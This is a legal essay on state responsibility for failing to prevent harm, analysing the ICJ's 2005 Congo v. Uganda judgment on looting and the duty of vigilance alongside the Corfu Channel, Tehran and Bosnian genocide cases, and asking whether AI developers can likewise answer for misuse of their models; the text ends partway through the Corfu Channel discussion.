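# State responsibility for failing to prevent harm by one's own forces, and whether AI developers can be held responsible in the same way for misuse of their models

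## The Congo war and the basic rules of state responsibility

State responsibility is the set of international rules on when a state has broken the law and must repair the damage. A state can be responsible for what its officials and soldiers do, and for what they fail to prevent. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, held Uganda responsible on both grounds in *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Ugandan soldiers had taken part in looting in the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), and Uganda had not done enough to stop them.

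Companies that build artificial intelligence face a similar question. If a state is responsible for failing to stop looting, should a developer be responsible for failing to stop misuse of its models? A developer is the company that trains an AI model and decides how to release it. Misuse is the use of a model by someone outside the developer to harm others, for instance by defrauding them or breaking into their computers. A hosted model runs on the servers of the developer or a partner, so the developer can see how people use it, limit that use or cut it off. An open-weight model has parameters, the numbers set by training, that anyone can download and run, and the developer cannot recall them. The ruling binds states and not companies, so the comparison has to rest on an argument from the rules for states and the facts to which the Court applied them.

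### Ugandan troops in the Congo, 1998 to 2003

In 1997 a rebel alliance, the AFDL, overthrew President Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire with support from Uganda and Rwanda. Its leader, Laurent-Désiré Kabila, took office on 29 May, and the country became the DRC. The new government had weak control over its eastern provinces, where insurgents hostile to Uganda operated. According to Uganda, Kabila invited its army, the Uganda Peoples' Defence Forces (UPDF), to cross the border and deal with them. Uganda sent two battalions in December 1997 and a third in April 1998, when the two governments also signed a protocol on border security.

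The arrangement broke down within a few months. On 28 July 1998 Kabila announced the end of Rwanda's military presence in the country and, in a closing phrase, that of all foreign forces. Uganda argued that he meant only the Rwandans. The judges thought the wording ambiguous and relied on other evidence. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005) explains that the DRC accused Rwanda and Uganda of invasion at a summit in Victoria Falls on 7 and 8 August, so any consent had ended by 8 August at the latest. Even before then, the consent had covered only action against rebels near the eastern border.

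On 11 September 1998 Uganda decided to enlarge its force and seize airfields and river ports across northern and eastern Congo, and by July 1999 it held the airport at Gbadolite. Uganda claimed self-defence. According to the headnote of the full judgment, *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), this claim failed partly because Uganda did not say that the Congolese army had attacked it and had never told the UN Security Council that it needed to act in self-defence. The Court found a grave violation of the ban on the use of force. However, it found too little evidence for the DRC's allegation that Ugandan troops had joined an airborne assault on Kitona, on the Atlantic coast some 1,800 kilometres from where the planes took off.

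Uganda helped two Congolese rebel movements fight Kabila's government: the Congo Liberation Movement (MLC), led by Jean-Pierre Bemba, and the Congolese Rally for Democracy (RCD). It admitted giving the two movements political and military support but denied founding either. The Hema and Lendu communities were also fighting each other in Ituri, a north-eastern district on the Ugandan border. UN reports that the judges relied on described Ugandan soldiers helping Hema take Lendu land, and attributed some 10,000 deaths to the clashes of August 2000. Uganda and Rwanda also turned on each other, and their armies fought in the city of Kisangani in 1999 and 2000. A UN mission counted more than 760 civilians killed by the shelling there.

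A ceasefire agreement signed in Lusaka on 10 July 1999 provided for all foreign forces to leave. Uganda began withdrawing battalions in June 2000 and finished in June 2003.

### The case

The DRC sued Uganda on 23 June 1999, during the war. It did not need Uganda's consent to the case because both states had already accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The application was mainly about aggression, but it also asked for compensation for looting and the removal of property. A year later the Court ordered both states to refrain from armed action and to ensure respect for human rights in the conflict zone. It later found that Uganda had not complied. Uganda filed counter-claims, two of which the Court agreed to hear.

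In its main written pleadings on natural resources, the DRC accused Uganda itself of exploiting Congolese resources and pillaging Congolese wealth. Its final submissions, presented at the hearing of 25 April 2005, added that Uganda had failed to take adequate measures to prevent illegal exploitation by persons under its jurisdiction or control, or had failed to punish them. This addition gave the later argument about prevention a much stronger basis in the DRC's formal claims.

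Proof was difficult because each side had filed a large amount of material, much of it partisan. The judges said they would treat evidence prepared specially for the case with caution. They preferred accounts from the time by people with direct knowledge, and gave particular attention to reliable admissions against a state's own interest. They found a Ugandan inquiry especially useful. In May 2001 the Ugandan government had set up a commission under Justice David Porter to investigate the exploitation of Congolese resources, and experienced judges had cross-examined its witnesses.

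The Court delivered its judgment on 19 December 2005. If the two states could not agree on the amount of reparation, the Court would decide it in a later phase. The Court also found the DRC responsible for attacks on the Ugandan embassy in Kinshasa and the maltreatment of Ugandan diplomats.

### Attribution and breach

The judges drew on the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) for the general rules. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts that codifies international law. Although its articles are not a treaty, lawyers generally regard most of them as customary law, which binds states because they follow it as a matter of legal duty.

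The articles deal only with what the Commission calls secondary rules, which determine when a state is responsible and what consequences follow. The primary rules, which set out what a state must or must not do, come from treaties and custom. So a state that complains of another's failure to prevent harm must first identify a primary rule that required prevention.

Under Article 2, a wrongful act has two elements, attribution and breach. Attribution means treating the conduct of a person or group as the conduct of the state. A state can act only through people, so the law has to settle whose conduct counts. Breach means that the state's act "is not in conformity with what is required of it" by an obligation (International Law Commission, 2001, Article 12). Either element can be present without the other, since a soldier's conduct may count as the state's and be lawful, while a private citizen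 may do something terrible that no rule attributes to any state.

An omission can satisfy both elements. The International Law Commission notes that claims based on omissions are at least as numerous as claims based on positive acts, and sees no difference in principle between them. Its first example is the Corfu Channel case of 1949. The Court held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that there were mines in its waters and did nothing to warn foreign ships. The Court did not need to find that Albania had laid the mines.

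The same reasoning explains how a state can answer for harm that private people cause. If a crowd seizes a foreign embassy and the police stand by when they ought to protect it, their inaction is the host state's own conduct and breaches its duty to protect embassies. The crowd's act is not, as such, the act of the state. The Court reasoned this way about Iranian officials after the American embassy in Tehran was seized in 1979. This part of the law, which holds a state responsible for its own failure to protect, comes closest to the position of an AI developer whose users do harm.

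The articles do not generally require an intention to harm, and they do not always require damage. The primary rule determines whether either matters. Some obligations depend on what the state knew or whether it exercised due diligence, which roughly means taking the steps a reasonable actor would have taken.

### Organs, disobedient organs and outside groups

Under Article 4, the first rule of attribution, the conduct of any state organ is the conduct of the state. An organ can be a parliament, a court, an army or a single official, whatever its rank. The International Court of Justice considered an order by the mayor of Palermo to requisition an industrial plant in a claim against Italy. The UPDF was an even clearer case because an army is an organ of its state.

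Under Article 7, a state is responsible for an organ that exceeds its authority or ignores its instructions, provided that the organ was acting in its official capacity. In the Caire case of 1929, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national. When that failed, they took him to their barracks and shot him. A French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means available to them only because of it. The Spanish government had given a practical reason for such a rule in 1898. It argued that outsiders can rarely prove whether an official was acting on orders, so allowing states to disown their agents would in effect permit abuse.

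The rule doesn't cover purely private acts, which can be hard to distinguish from official ones. The International Law Commission observes that the distinction may not be necessary where misconduct is systematic or recurrent, because the state knew or should have known about it and had a duty to act against it. A long run of similar incidents therefore shifts the question from whether an officer's act was the state's to why the state didn't prevent it.

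The rule is stricter for soldiers in wartime. Article 3 of the *Hague Convention (IV) on War on Land and its Annexed Regulations* (1907) makes a warring state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The International Court of Justice relied on that rule and dismissed the argument that individual Ugandan soldiers had not been exercising governmental authority, because their military status and function were sufficient.

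Article 8 covers people who belong to no state organ. Their conduct counts as the state's if they were in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control. This includes, for example, private individuals whom a government recruits and sends as "volunteers" on a mission into a neighbouring country. Supplying a group with money and weapons is not enough, as the Court decided in 1986 in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had financed and supported the contras, a rebel force fighting the Nicaraguan government. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did. For that, Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras committed abuses.

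In the Tadić case, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did not think such a strict test was needed in every case. For organised armed groups, it required only "overall control", meaning that the state helps plan and supervise the group's military operations in addition to financing and equipping it. The International Law Commission replied that the tribunal was trying individuals for crimes, not deciding the responsibility of states. That reply limits the conflict between the two courts, but it does little to explain why the looser test would be wrong for states.

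The disagreement made no difference in the Congo case. The judges found no credible evidence that Uganda had created the MLC, and no proof that it controlled, or could control, how Bemba used Ugandan help. Bemba had insisted at the time that he was in charge. The MLC was therefore neither an organ of Uganda nor a group under its direction, and its acts were not attributable to Uganda, although Uganda had trained and supported its fighters.

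### Occupation and pillage

The primary rules on looting came from the laws of war. Neither Uganda nor the DRC had joined the Hague Convention of 1907, which applies only between its parties, but the Court applied the regulations annexed to it because they have become customary law.

Under Article 42 of those regulations, territory is occupied once a hostile army has actually brought it under its authority, and only as far as that authority reaches. The International Court of Justice read this to mean that the foreign army must have replaced the local government's authority with its own, and that the presence of troops is not enough. The army need not have set up a formal military administration, and its reasons for being there are irrelevant.

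Ituri met the test because General Kazini, who commanded the Ugandan forces in the DRC, created a new province there in June 1999 and appointed Adèle Lotsove as its governor. It did not matter whether Kazini had disobeyed orders, because the appointment showed that Uganda was in charge. Kisangani Airport did not meet the test, even though Uganda acknowledged having "administrative control" of it, and neither did the areas that Congolese rebels governed. Uganda was therefore the Occupying Power in only one district of the much larger area where its troops had operated.

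Article 43 obliges an occupier to take all the measures in its power to restore and ensure public order and safety, as far as possible. The Court understood this to include protecting the inhabitants from violence and not tolerating violence by any third party. Because the duty extends only to what the occupier can do, the occupier does not have to guarantee that no crime will occur.

The ban on pillage has no such qualifications. Article 47 of the Hague Regulations and Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in wartime, both forbid it. The ICRC's *Rule 52. Pillage*, part of the Red Cross study of customary law, treats the ban as a special case of the general prohibition of theft. It cites a dictionary definition of pillage as the forcible taking of private property by an invading army from the enemy's subjects, and adds that for the war crime of pillage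 the taking must be for private or personal use. A soldier who takes gold to sell cannot justify it as lawful requisition. The Hague Regulations allow an occupying army to requisition supplies only for its own needs and in proportion to what the country can bear, and require it to pay or give a receipt.

The ban on pillage binds a foreign army wherever it is present, but the duty to keep order under Article 43 arises only in occupied territory. The Hague Convention also requires governments to issue instructions to their land forces that conform to the regulations. Under Article 3, a government that has issued these instructions is still responsible for soldiers who disobey them.

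## What the Court decided about the looting

The DRC accused Uganda both of looting and of failing to prevent looting. The International Court of Justice ruled on these claims in paragraphs 242 to 250 of its 2005 judgment, building on its earlier conclusions about occupation (paragraphs 178 to 180) and about soldiers (paragraphs 213 and 214). It made four findings, which depend on who did the looting and where. Two of them mention a "duty of vigilance", the Court's term for Uganda's duty to prevent abuses.

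| Who looted | Where | What the Court found | Would adequate precautions have been a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the UPDF | Anywhere in the DRC | The looting was Uganda's own wrongful act | No |
| Members of the UPDF | Anywhere in the DRC | Uganda also broke its duty of vigilance by not stopping them | Yes, but only to this breach |
| Private persons and rebel groups | Ituri | Uganda broke its duty as Occupying Power to prevent looting | Yes |
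| Rebel groups | Outside Ituri | Uganda did not break its duty of vigilance | Uganda had no breach to answer |

The Court found Uganda responsible for its soldiers' looting because they belonged to its army. It also found Uganda responsible for doing too little to stop them, but the first finding did not depend on the second. A common summary of the case, that Uganda was liable for its soldiers because it failed to prevent their looting, merges the two findings.

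### Looting by Ugandan soldiers

Most of the evidence came from the Porter Commission, Uganda's own inquiry. The Commission found that the exploitation of Congolese resources began in 1998 or earlier. It found that senior officers had taken part on their own account and through contacts inside the Congo, that individual soldiers had taken advantage of their postings, and that private traders living in Uganda had joined in. The Commission had no doubt that Ugandan soldiers, like fighters of the rebel RCD, were imposing a tax on gold. It was more cautious about looting in the narrow sense, at least in the passage the Court quoted, where it said it could not "exclude the possibility" that individual soldiers had looted or that senior officers had supported them.

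The judges were more definite. They found "ample credible and persuasive evidence" that officers and soldiers, including the most senior, had looted, plundered and exploited Congolese resources. However, they also relied on other parts of the Commission's report, including one headed "Organised Looting", and Uganda had conceded the main point, that some soldiers had looted or traded illegally. It argued only that they had done so privately and against orders.

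The Court found no credible evidence that the Ugandan government had a policy of exploiting Congolese resources, or that it had sent its army into the Congo to get them. Uganda was still responsible for the looting under the Hague Convention's wartime rule on soldiers' acts, even though the looters had disobeyed orders.

Only one of the seventeen judges, James Kateka, voted against the finding on looting. Uganda had chosen him to sit in the case because it had no judge of its own on the Court. He accepted Uganda's argument about private conduct, and in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* (2005) he relied on the International Law Commission's exception for officials who act as private individuals. But that exception belongs to the general rule on state officials, and the Court was applying the stricter wartime rule. Kateka did not explain why the stricter rule should not apply.

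Kateka's doubts about the evidence deserve more attention. He thought such a serious charge called for a higher standard of proof, and dismissed some of the UN reports on Congolese resources as gossip. One report, for example, repeated a claim that three presidents held shares in a bank in Kigali, then stated in the same paragraph that they did not. He argued that without those reports, the Court was relying too heavily on a single source. This objection is weaker here than it would be against most single sources, because the source was an inquiry that Uganda itself had set up, and Uganda cited its findings in its own defence when they helped its case.

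The Court found that the soldiers had broken the ban on pillage. The DRC had relied partly on the principle of permanent sovereignty over natural resources, which the UN General Assembly set out in 1962 and which recognises a state's rights over the resources in its territory. The judges accepted that this principle was part of customary law, but they saw nothing in the Assembly's resolutions to suggest that it covered looting by members of an invading army.

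The Court criticised Uganda's efforts to control its troops, but it held at the end of paragraph 246 that Uganda was responsible "in any event" because members of its armed forces had committed the unlawful acts, whatever measures its authorities had taken. So a government that had sent inspectors to every unit and court-martialled every thief would still have been responsible for the thefts. This very strict rule depends entirely on the looters being Uganda's own soldiers. Anyone arguing that an AI developer is responsible on the same terms would have to show that its users resemble soldiers in the relevant way.

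### Orders that nobody checked

Uganda's best evidence of vigilance was a radio message that President Yoweri Museveni sent on 15 December 1998 to commanding officers and all UPDF units in the Congo. In the text, which Kateka reproduced, Museveni ordered them to ensure that no officer or soldier there engaged in business, and to report to him any other public servant who tried to do so. Uganda added that it had accepted the Porter Commission's recommendation to open criminal investigations into individual soldiers.

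General Kazini, the commander in the Congo, replied to the order in writing. The Commission read his reply as admitting that some top officers had planned from the beginning to do business there. Commanders were trading in partnership with Ugandans, and military aircraft were flying Congolese businessmen to Entebbe and taking goods from Kampala back to the Congo. Kazini issued some orders against this use of aircraft, but the flights continued. In another radio message he noted that officers in Bunia and at Kisangani Airport were doing business in defiance of the president's instructions. He also knew about gold mining, smuggling and the looting of civilians.

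The Commission thought Kazini had written his messages, which looked like an effort to restore discipline, "to cover himself, rather than to prompt action". It found that he took no real action until the matter became public, did not inform the president, and hardly followed up the orders he gave.

The International Court of Justice adopted this account and found a breach of the duty of vigilance, because Kazini had promised to deal with the misconduct and had done nothing, and because the Ugandan government had not verified that anyone was carrying out its orders. It also quoted the Commission's description of "deliberate and persistent indiscipline by commanders in the field", which Kazini had tolerated and even encouraged.

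Kazini's inaction would probably have been enough for a breach, because he was a senior state official who knew about the misconduct and had the power to stop it. But the Court also faulted the government for not checking whether Museveni's order was being followed. It did so even though the order was clear and the general responsible for enforcing it had withheld information from Museveni. An order to stop abuse is therefore not adequate prevention if the government could check whether it works but doesn't, even when a subordinate stays silent.

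It is harder to say how much checking would have been enough. The passage the judges quoted criticised incompetent or missing inquiries and a failure to deal with indiscipline at senior levels, which suggests that a government should investigate reports of abuse and be willing to punish commanders as well as ordinary soldiers. The Court did not say how often Uganda should have inspected its units, or whether an honest but clumsy effort would have satisfied the duty. It did not need to, because Uganda had made hardly any effort. The case is therefore good authority that paper instructions are not enough, but it gives little guidance on how much more a government must do.

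The legal source of the duty is also unclear. The DRC had linked the duty of vigilance to the principle that states must respect each other's sovereignty over natural resources. The Court decided that this principle did not apply, but two paragraphs later it found a breach of the duty without naming the rule that created it. The most likely source is the ban on pillage, since an army can hardly comply with it while its generals let soldiers loot. But this is an inference, and without a clear primary rule the finding is harder to apply to other situations.

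### What the finding on vigilance adds

Uganda was responsible for its soldiers' looting whether or not it had tried to stop them, so the Court's further finding that it failed to stop them can look superfluous, since it concerns the same thefts and the same victims. The Court included that finding in the conclusion of its reasoning, in paragraph 250, but left it out of the formal decision on which the judges voted. The formal decision mentions only the soldiers' looting and Uganda's failure to prevent looting in Ituri.

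The DRC had complained of inadequate prevention as well as pillage, so the finding addresses part of its claim. The superiors' failure to stop their soldiers from stealing was also a separate wrong from the theft itself.

This would have mattered more if Uganda had won its argument that a soldier who stole gold was acting purely for himself, so that the theft was not Uganda's act. Kazini's failure to enforce discipline would still have been a failure in his official duties, and so attributable to Uganda. But Uganda would then have been responsible only for inadequate supervision, and evidence of real supervision would have been a complete defence.

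This is the more useful half of paragraph 246 for AI developers. If their users are not their "soldiers", the strict rule doesn't apply, and the argument has to be about how good their precautions were. The Court's treatment of Kazini's messages shows how a judge might examine a usage policy that a company publishes but doesn't enforce.

### Private looters in Ituri

In Ituri, the district that Uganda occupied, Uganda had a duty to prevent looting not only by its soldiers but also by private persons (paragraph 248) and by rebel groups "acting on their own account" (paragraph 179). This duty came from Uganda's authority over the territory, and it applied even to people Uganda did not control. Unlike looting by its soldiers, their looting did not count as Uganda's own act, but Uganda was responsible for failing to take appropriate measures against it.

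The Court's main example was a trading company that the Porter Commission called Victoria. The company bought diamonds, gold and coffee in Bunia, the capital of Ituri, and in several towns elsewhere, and paid taxes to the rebel MLC. The Commission said it smuggled diamonds through Uganda. Kazini had instructed his commanders in six towns, including Bunia, to let the company do business uninterrupted. The Commission called him an active supporter of the company and found it "difficult to believe that he was not profiting".

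This evidence makes the breach easy to accept, but it also limits what we can conclude from the case about states that merely fail to act. Uganda's top general in the Congo had protected the company Victoria, and the judges observed that high-ranking officers had facilitated the illegal traffic instead of preventing it. A court could reasonably be more lenient with an occupier that knew of a smuggling network, tried to close it down and failed.

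Uganda also argued that it lacked the means to keep order. It had fewer than 10,000 soldiers in the whole DRC at the height of the deployment, and it said that only an international force could have controlled the ethnic violence in Ituri. One of the judges who voted for the finding on looting thought the majority had neglected this problem. *Separate opinion of Judge Parra-Aranguren* (2005) stresses that continuing disorder does not by itself put an occupier in breach, and notes that rebels were still active in the region after the Ugandans had left, despite the presence of more than 15,000 UN soldiers.

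That is a serious answer to the accusation that Uganda failed to stop fighting between communities, but a weak one to the evidence about Victoria, because Kazini did not need more troops to stop helping a smuggler. The Court, however, went well beyond Victoria. It held Uganda in breach in respect of "all acts of looting, plundering and exploitation" in the occupied territory, without asking what the UPDF could have done about, say, a militia robbing a remote village. The judges had said they did not need to make findings on every incident. Parra-Aranguren wanted the DRC to prove in the compensation phase, act by act, that Uganda had committed the looting or occupied the place where it happened.

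Uganda also argued in its defence that any exploitation had benefited the local population, as the laws of war allow. The Court found no reliable evidence that it had.

### Rebels outside Ituri

The DRC also held Uganda responsible for looting by the rebel movements that governed much of northern and eastern Congo. It argued that a state must restrain its own nationals and any groups it controls, wherever they operate. Uganda replied that it had no power over the rebels' administration. It also denied any duty to ban trade with rebel-held areas, because the people there depended on that trade.

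The International Court of Justice rejected the DRC's claim in two sentences. It found that Uganda had not controlled the rebels and so had not breached its duty of vigilance over their looting outside Ituri. When the Court decided compensation in 2022, it therefore could not award reparation for the rebels' damage outside Ituri on the ground that Uganda had failed to prevent it.

The Court reasoned too quickly when it referred back to its earlier passage on control, because that passage was about attribution. A duty to prevent harm is useful precisely when the conduct cannot be attributed to the state. The Court held Uganda to such a duty in Ituri over people it did not control, yet outside Ituri it treated the lack of control as decisive, without asking whether Uganda could have influenced the rebels in some other way.

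Uganda may well have had such influence. It had trained and supplied Bemba's fighters, and it told the International Court of Justice that its help had been "always limited and heavily conditioned". A supporter that can attach conditions about military aims can presumably attach one about looting. However, the judges had found no proof that Uganda "could control" how Bemba used its help, and that finding concerns Uganda's ability as well as its actual conduct. The finding was about Bemba's group, the MLC, but the Court relied on it in paragraph 247 for rebel groups in general.

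The Court held that Uganda's military and financial support for the rebels violated the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. But as far as this judgment goes, Uganda had no duty to prevent the rebels from looting.

### Did Uganda occupy more than Ituri?

Uganda had a duty to restrain private looters only in the territory it occupied. Judge Pieter Kooijmans, who voted with the majority on looting, thought the Court had defined that territory too narrowly. In *Separate opinion of Judge Kooijmans* (2005), he argued that Uganda had occupied every area it invaded, from the day it seized each place until the Lusaka ceasefire agreement of 10 July 1999.

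The majority required the Ugandan army to have actually replaced the government's authority with its own. Kooijmans preferred a test from American and British military manuals. Under this test, the invasion must have made the old government unable to exercise its authority, and the invader must be in a position to replace that authority with its own, even if it has not done so.

Kooijmans thought both conditions were met. Uganda held the airports and military bases, which were the "nerve centres of governmental authority" in a region with few other links to the capital. The Congolese government had been weak there before the war, but the invasion removed what authority it still had. The invasion also allowed the rebels to take over, because the government would otherwise have been much better able to resist them. Kooijmans considered it legally irrelevant whether Uganda then governed directly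 or left that to local forces.

He accepted that the position changed with the Lusaka agreement. The agreement recognised the MLC and the RCD as participants in a national dialogue about rebuilding the Congolese state, so they had a share in public authority. After that, Uganda remained an occupier only where it kept full control, as in Ituri.

If Kooijmans was right, Uganda would have had a duty to restrain looting by rebels and traders across a much larger area for most of a year. His view also addresses the danger that, under the majority's test, an army can destroy a government's authority, hand the territory to friendly rebels, and avoid the duties it would have had if it had governed the place itself. This matters because modern invaders rarely set up an open military government and often prefer to work through local allies.

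The majority's reading fits the text of the Hague Regulations better than Kooijmans's does. Article 42 refers to territory "actually placed" under the hostile army's authority, which suggests that the army must exercise authority, not just be able to. Kooijmans also inferred too readily that because Uganda had removed the government's authority, it had replaced it with its own. An invader can remove a government's authority without being able to control the territory afterwards. Even the 1880 manual he quoted requires the invading state to be "alone in a position to maintain order", and Uganda was not alone where rebels were running the administration.

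Kooijmans could answer that a broad definition of occupation would not have required Uganda to do the impossible, since an occupier only has to do what is in its power. The Court could have found that Uganda occupied these areas and then asked what Uganda could realistically have done about looting in each of them. That would have been a better inquiry than the one the Court made, because it would have treated the rebels' independence as evidence of what Uganda could do, not as a reason to end the discussion. But the Court could have taken this approach only if the law of occupation applied, and on that point the majority had the stronger argument.

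Parra-Aranguren thought the majority had overstated the extent of Uganda's occupation, which did not cover even the whole of Ituri in his view. He argued that appointing a governor did not prove that she could govern the entire district, and that holding Bunia no more proved control of Ituri than holding Kinshasa proved control of the Congo. UN investigators had reported that Rwanda and many armed groups were also active in the district. In a separate case against Rwanda, the DRC itself had claimed that Rwandan troops had occupied parts of the province to which Ituri had belonged.

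The majority based the duty to restrain others on authority over the place where they acted, while Kooijmans gave more weight to Uganda's part in creating the situation. A similar disagreement arises in the debate about open-weight models, because a company that releases such a model may make some misuse possible without keeping any power over the people who misuse it.

### Who has to show that a state tried?

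The Court also considered prevention when it ruled on Uganda's claim that Zaire, as the DRC was called until 1997, had tolerated Ugandan rebels who attacked across the border. The DRC admitted that such groups had operated on its territory since at least 1986, but the judges rejected the claim by fourteen votes to three. The border region was mountainous, more than 1,500 kilometres from the capital and almost without government presence, and neither state had been able to stop the rebels. On the evidence, the Court could not treat Zaire's inaction as toleration.

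Kateka and Parra-Aranguren both saw a double standard. The majority had accepted difficult terrain and weak government as reasons for the DRC's failure, but had rarely considered Ituri's geography when it judged Uganda. The difference in treatment is less unfair for looting, because the evidence showed Ugandan officers helping the looters, and no one had proved anything comparable about Zaire.

Two of the judges who voted against the majority on this claim thought the majority had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Tomka (2005), in *Declaration of Judge Tomka*, described vigilance as an obligation of conduct, which a state can meet by making proper efforts even if harm still occurs. But he argued that once harm has occurred, a court should presume the state did not make those efforts unless the state shows that it did. The DRC had given no credible information about any effort by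 Zaire.

Kooijmans agreed that a state under a duty of vigilance must show what it did and what difficulties it met. In his view, the DRC had proved a near-total absence of government in the east only for October 1996 to May 1997, and had not tried to prove that Zaire was powerless before then. Mountainous terrain might explain why a state's efforts had failed, but it did not justify making no effort.

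The Court was stricter about property taken from the Ugandan embassy in Kinshasa. It held the DRC responsible even though nobody could establish who had taken the property. The "mere fact that items were removed" was enough, because the treaty on diplomatic relations gives embassies special protection.

The burden of proof was hardly an issue in the looting case, because the Porter Commission had already questioned the officers and read their messages. Few claimants have such evidence. A state usually holds the records of what it did to prevent harm, just as a company usually holds the records of how it monitors its users. If the claimant has to prove a lack of effort, missing records will tend to protect the defendant, whereas under Tomka's presumption they would count against it.

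## What a duty to prevent requires

To judge whether a state tried hard enough to prevent harm, a court must know what the state was required to do. The Congo judgment gives limited help, because the judges found that Uganda had broken its duty of vigilance without explaining what such a duty requires. Other decisions of the same court, from a 1949 case about sea mines to a 2025 opinion on climate change, explain most of what it requires.

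A duty to prevent is an obligation to take steps to stop harm that others would do, and a state breaches it by its own omission. A breach has four elements. Some rule must have required prevention. The state must have known about the risk, or had reason to know. It must have had some capacity to influence the people who did the harm. It must also have failed to exercise due diligence, which means taking the measures that a reasonable state with the same knowledge and means would have taken.

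### Attribution, complicity and strict liability

Governments still confuse a duty to prevent harm with attribution, although under a duty to prevent, the harmful act remains the wrongdoer's. When the UN General Assembly requested an advisory opinion on climate change from the International Court of Justice, some participants in the proceedings argued that states could not be held responsible for greenhouse gases that private companies emit. In its July 2025 opinion, the Court replied that the companies' conduct did not need to be attributed to a state, because the state's wrong would be its own failure to regulate them with due diligence. Such opinions do not bind states, but they carry great weight as statements of the law.

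The same event can make a state responsible in both ways. On 4 November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. In *Case Concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980), the International Court of Justice divided the events into two phases. According to the Court's *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders*, the Iranian authorities knew during the attack that they needed to act and had the means to do so, but completely failed to use them. At that stage the militants' conduct did not count as Iran's own. Iran then had a duty to take every appropriate step to end the occupation. Instead, Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved it and decided to continue it, and the Court held that this made the continuing occupation an act of Iran. Iran therefore committed one wrong by failing to protect the embassy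 and another by adopting the seizure. The second wrong required an official decision to endorse what the militants had done, and slowness in ending the occupation would not have been enough.

A duty to prevent something implies a ban on doing it. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), on Bosnia's claim against Serbia under the Genocide Convention, explains that it would be paradoxical if states had to prevent genocide but could commit it through their own organs. A ban on doing something does not so easily imply a duty to prevent it, since a state may have a duty not to steal without having a duty to stop every thief. So even if the ban on pillage was the source of Uganda's duty of vigilance over its soldiers, extending that duty to cover outsiders would take a further rule.

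Complicity is closer to a failure to prevent, and the difference between them decided much of the Bosnian case. In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army killed thousands of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Serbia, which then formed a single state with Montenegro, had close political, military and financial links with that army. The International Court of Justice (2007) held that Serbia had not been complicit in the genocide but had failed to prevent it. Complicity requires positive help, given in the knowledge that genocide is about to happen or has begun, whereas a state can fail to prevent genocide by doing nothing when it knows, or has reason to know, of a serious danger. The complicity charge failed because Bosnia had not shown that anyone told the government in Belgrade of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica, but the evidence was enough to establish a failure to prevent.

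The distinction matters for AI developers because they both supply a model and decide how closely to watch its use. Releasing a model is an act, whereas ignoring signs that a customer is using it for fraud is an omission. Anyone applying the Bosnian case to a developer would have to specify which of these they object to, because the Court required much more knowledge for helping than for failing to act.

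Strict liability makes someone pay for harm however careful they were. The Court noted in its climate opinion that national laws often impose it on private companies for particular hazardous activities. A duty to prevent is an obligation of conduct, which a state meets by making proper efforts. An obligation of result is stricter, because a state breaches it whenever the result is not achieved. Uganda was strictly responsible for its soldiers' looting because the looting was attributed to it, regardless of how demanding the duty to prevent is.

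### A rule that requires prevention

A duty to prevent may come from a treaty. In Article I of the 1948 Genocide Convention, states undertake to prevent and punish genocide. Treaties on torture, terrorist bombings and attacks on diplomats or UN staff contain similar duties. In the Bosnian judgment, the Court stressed that the content of these duties varies with the wording of each treaty and the nature of the acts to be prevented.

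Custom is the other main source. In the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), on the Corfu Channel case between Britain and Albania, the judges relied on general principles rather than the Hague treaty on sea mines, which applied only in wartime. These principles included "elementary considerations of humanity" and every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. Environmental law contains a related duty. In a dispute over a Canadian smelter that was damaging property in the United States, an arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The modern version requires a state to use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from significantly damaging the environment of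 other states.

Each of these rules concerns something fairly definite, such as a territory, a border or a named crime. None requires a state to prevent every harm it could.

### Knowledge of the risk

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, the *Saumarez* and the *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016), from New York University's IILJ, lists 45 dead and 42 wounded. Minesweepers had cleared the channel in 1944 and checked it again in 1945, so somebody had laid the mines recently. Britain alleged that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. The Court found that Britain had not proved such a grave charge, and nobody ever established who laid the mines. The case therefore depended on whether Albania had known about them.

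The International Court of Justice refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they lay in its waters. A state's control of its territory does not prove that it knew, or should have known, about an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But that state also controls most of the evidence, so the Court allowed the victim to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

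Some of this evidence came from Albania's own behaviour. It had kept a close watch on the channel and fired towards British cruisers there in May 1946. After the British found the minefield in November, Albania protested about British ships in its waters but did not complain about whoever had laid the mines. It also did not open an investigation, although Greece had immediately appointed a commission to look into the explosions.

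The Court got the rest of its evidence from an experiment in which it sent naval experts to the Albanian coast to watch for a blacked-out motor vessel, 27 metres long, on a moonless night. From a lookout point at St George's Monastery, they could hear the vessel at 1,800 metres and see it at up to about 1,900. The minelayers would have passed within about 500 metres of the coast and spent more than two hours in the area. The judges concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

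Albania's lawyer had accepted that his government would be responsible if it had known in time to warn shipping. Lookouts reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion. Even if the minelayers had come only the night before, too late for Albania to notify all shipping, the coastal authorities could have warned these ships, but they made no attempt to do so.

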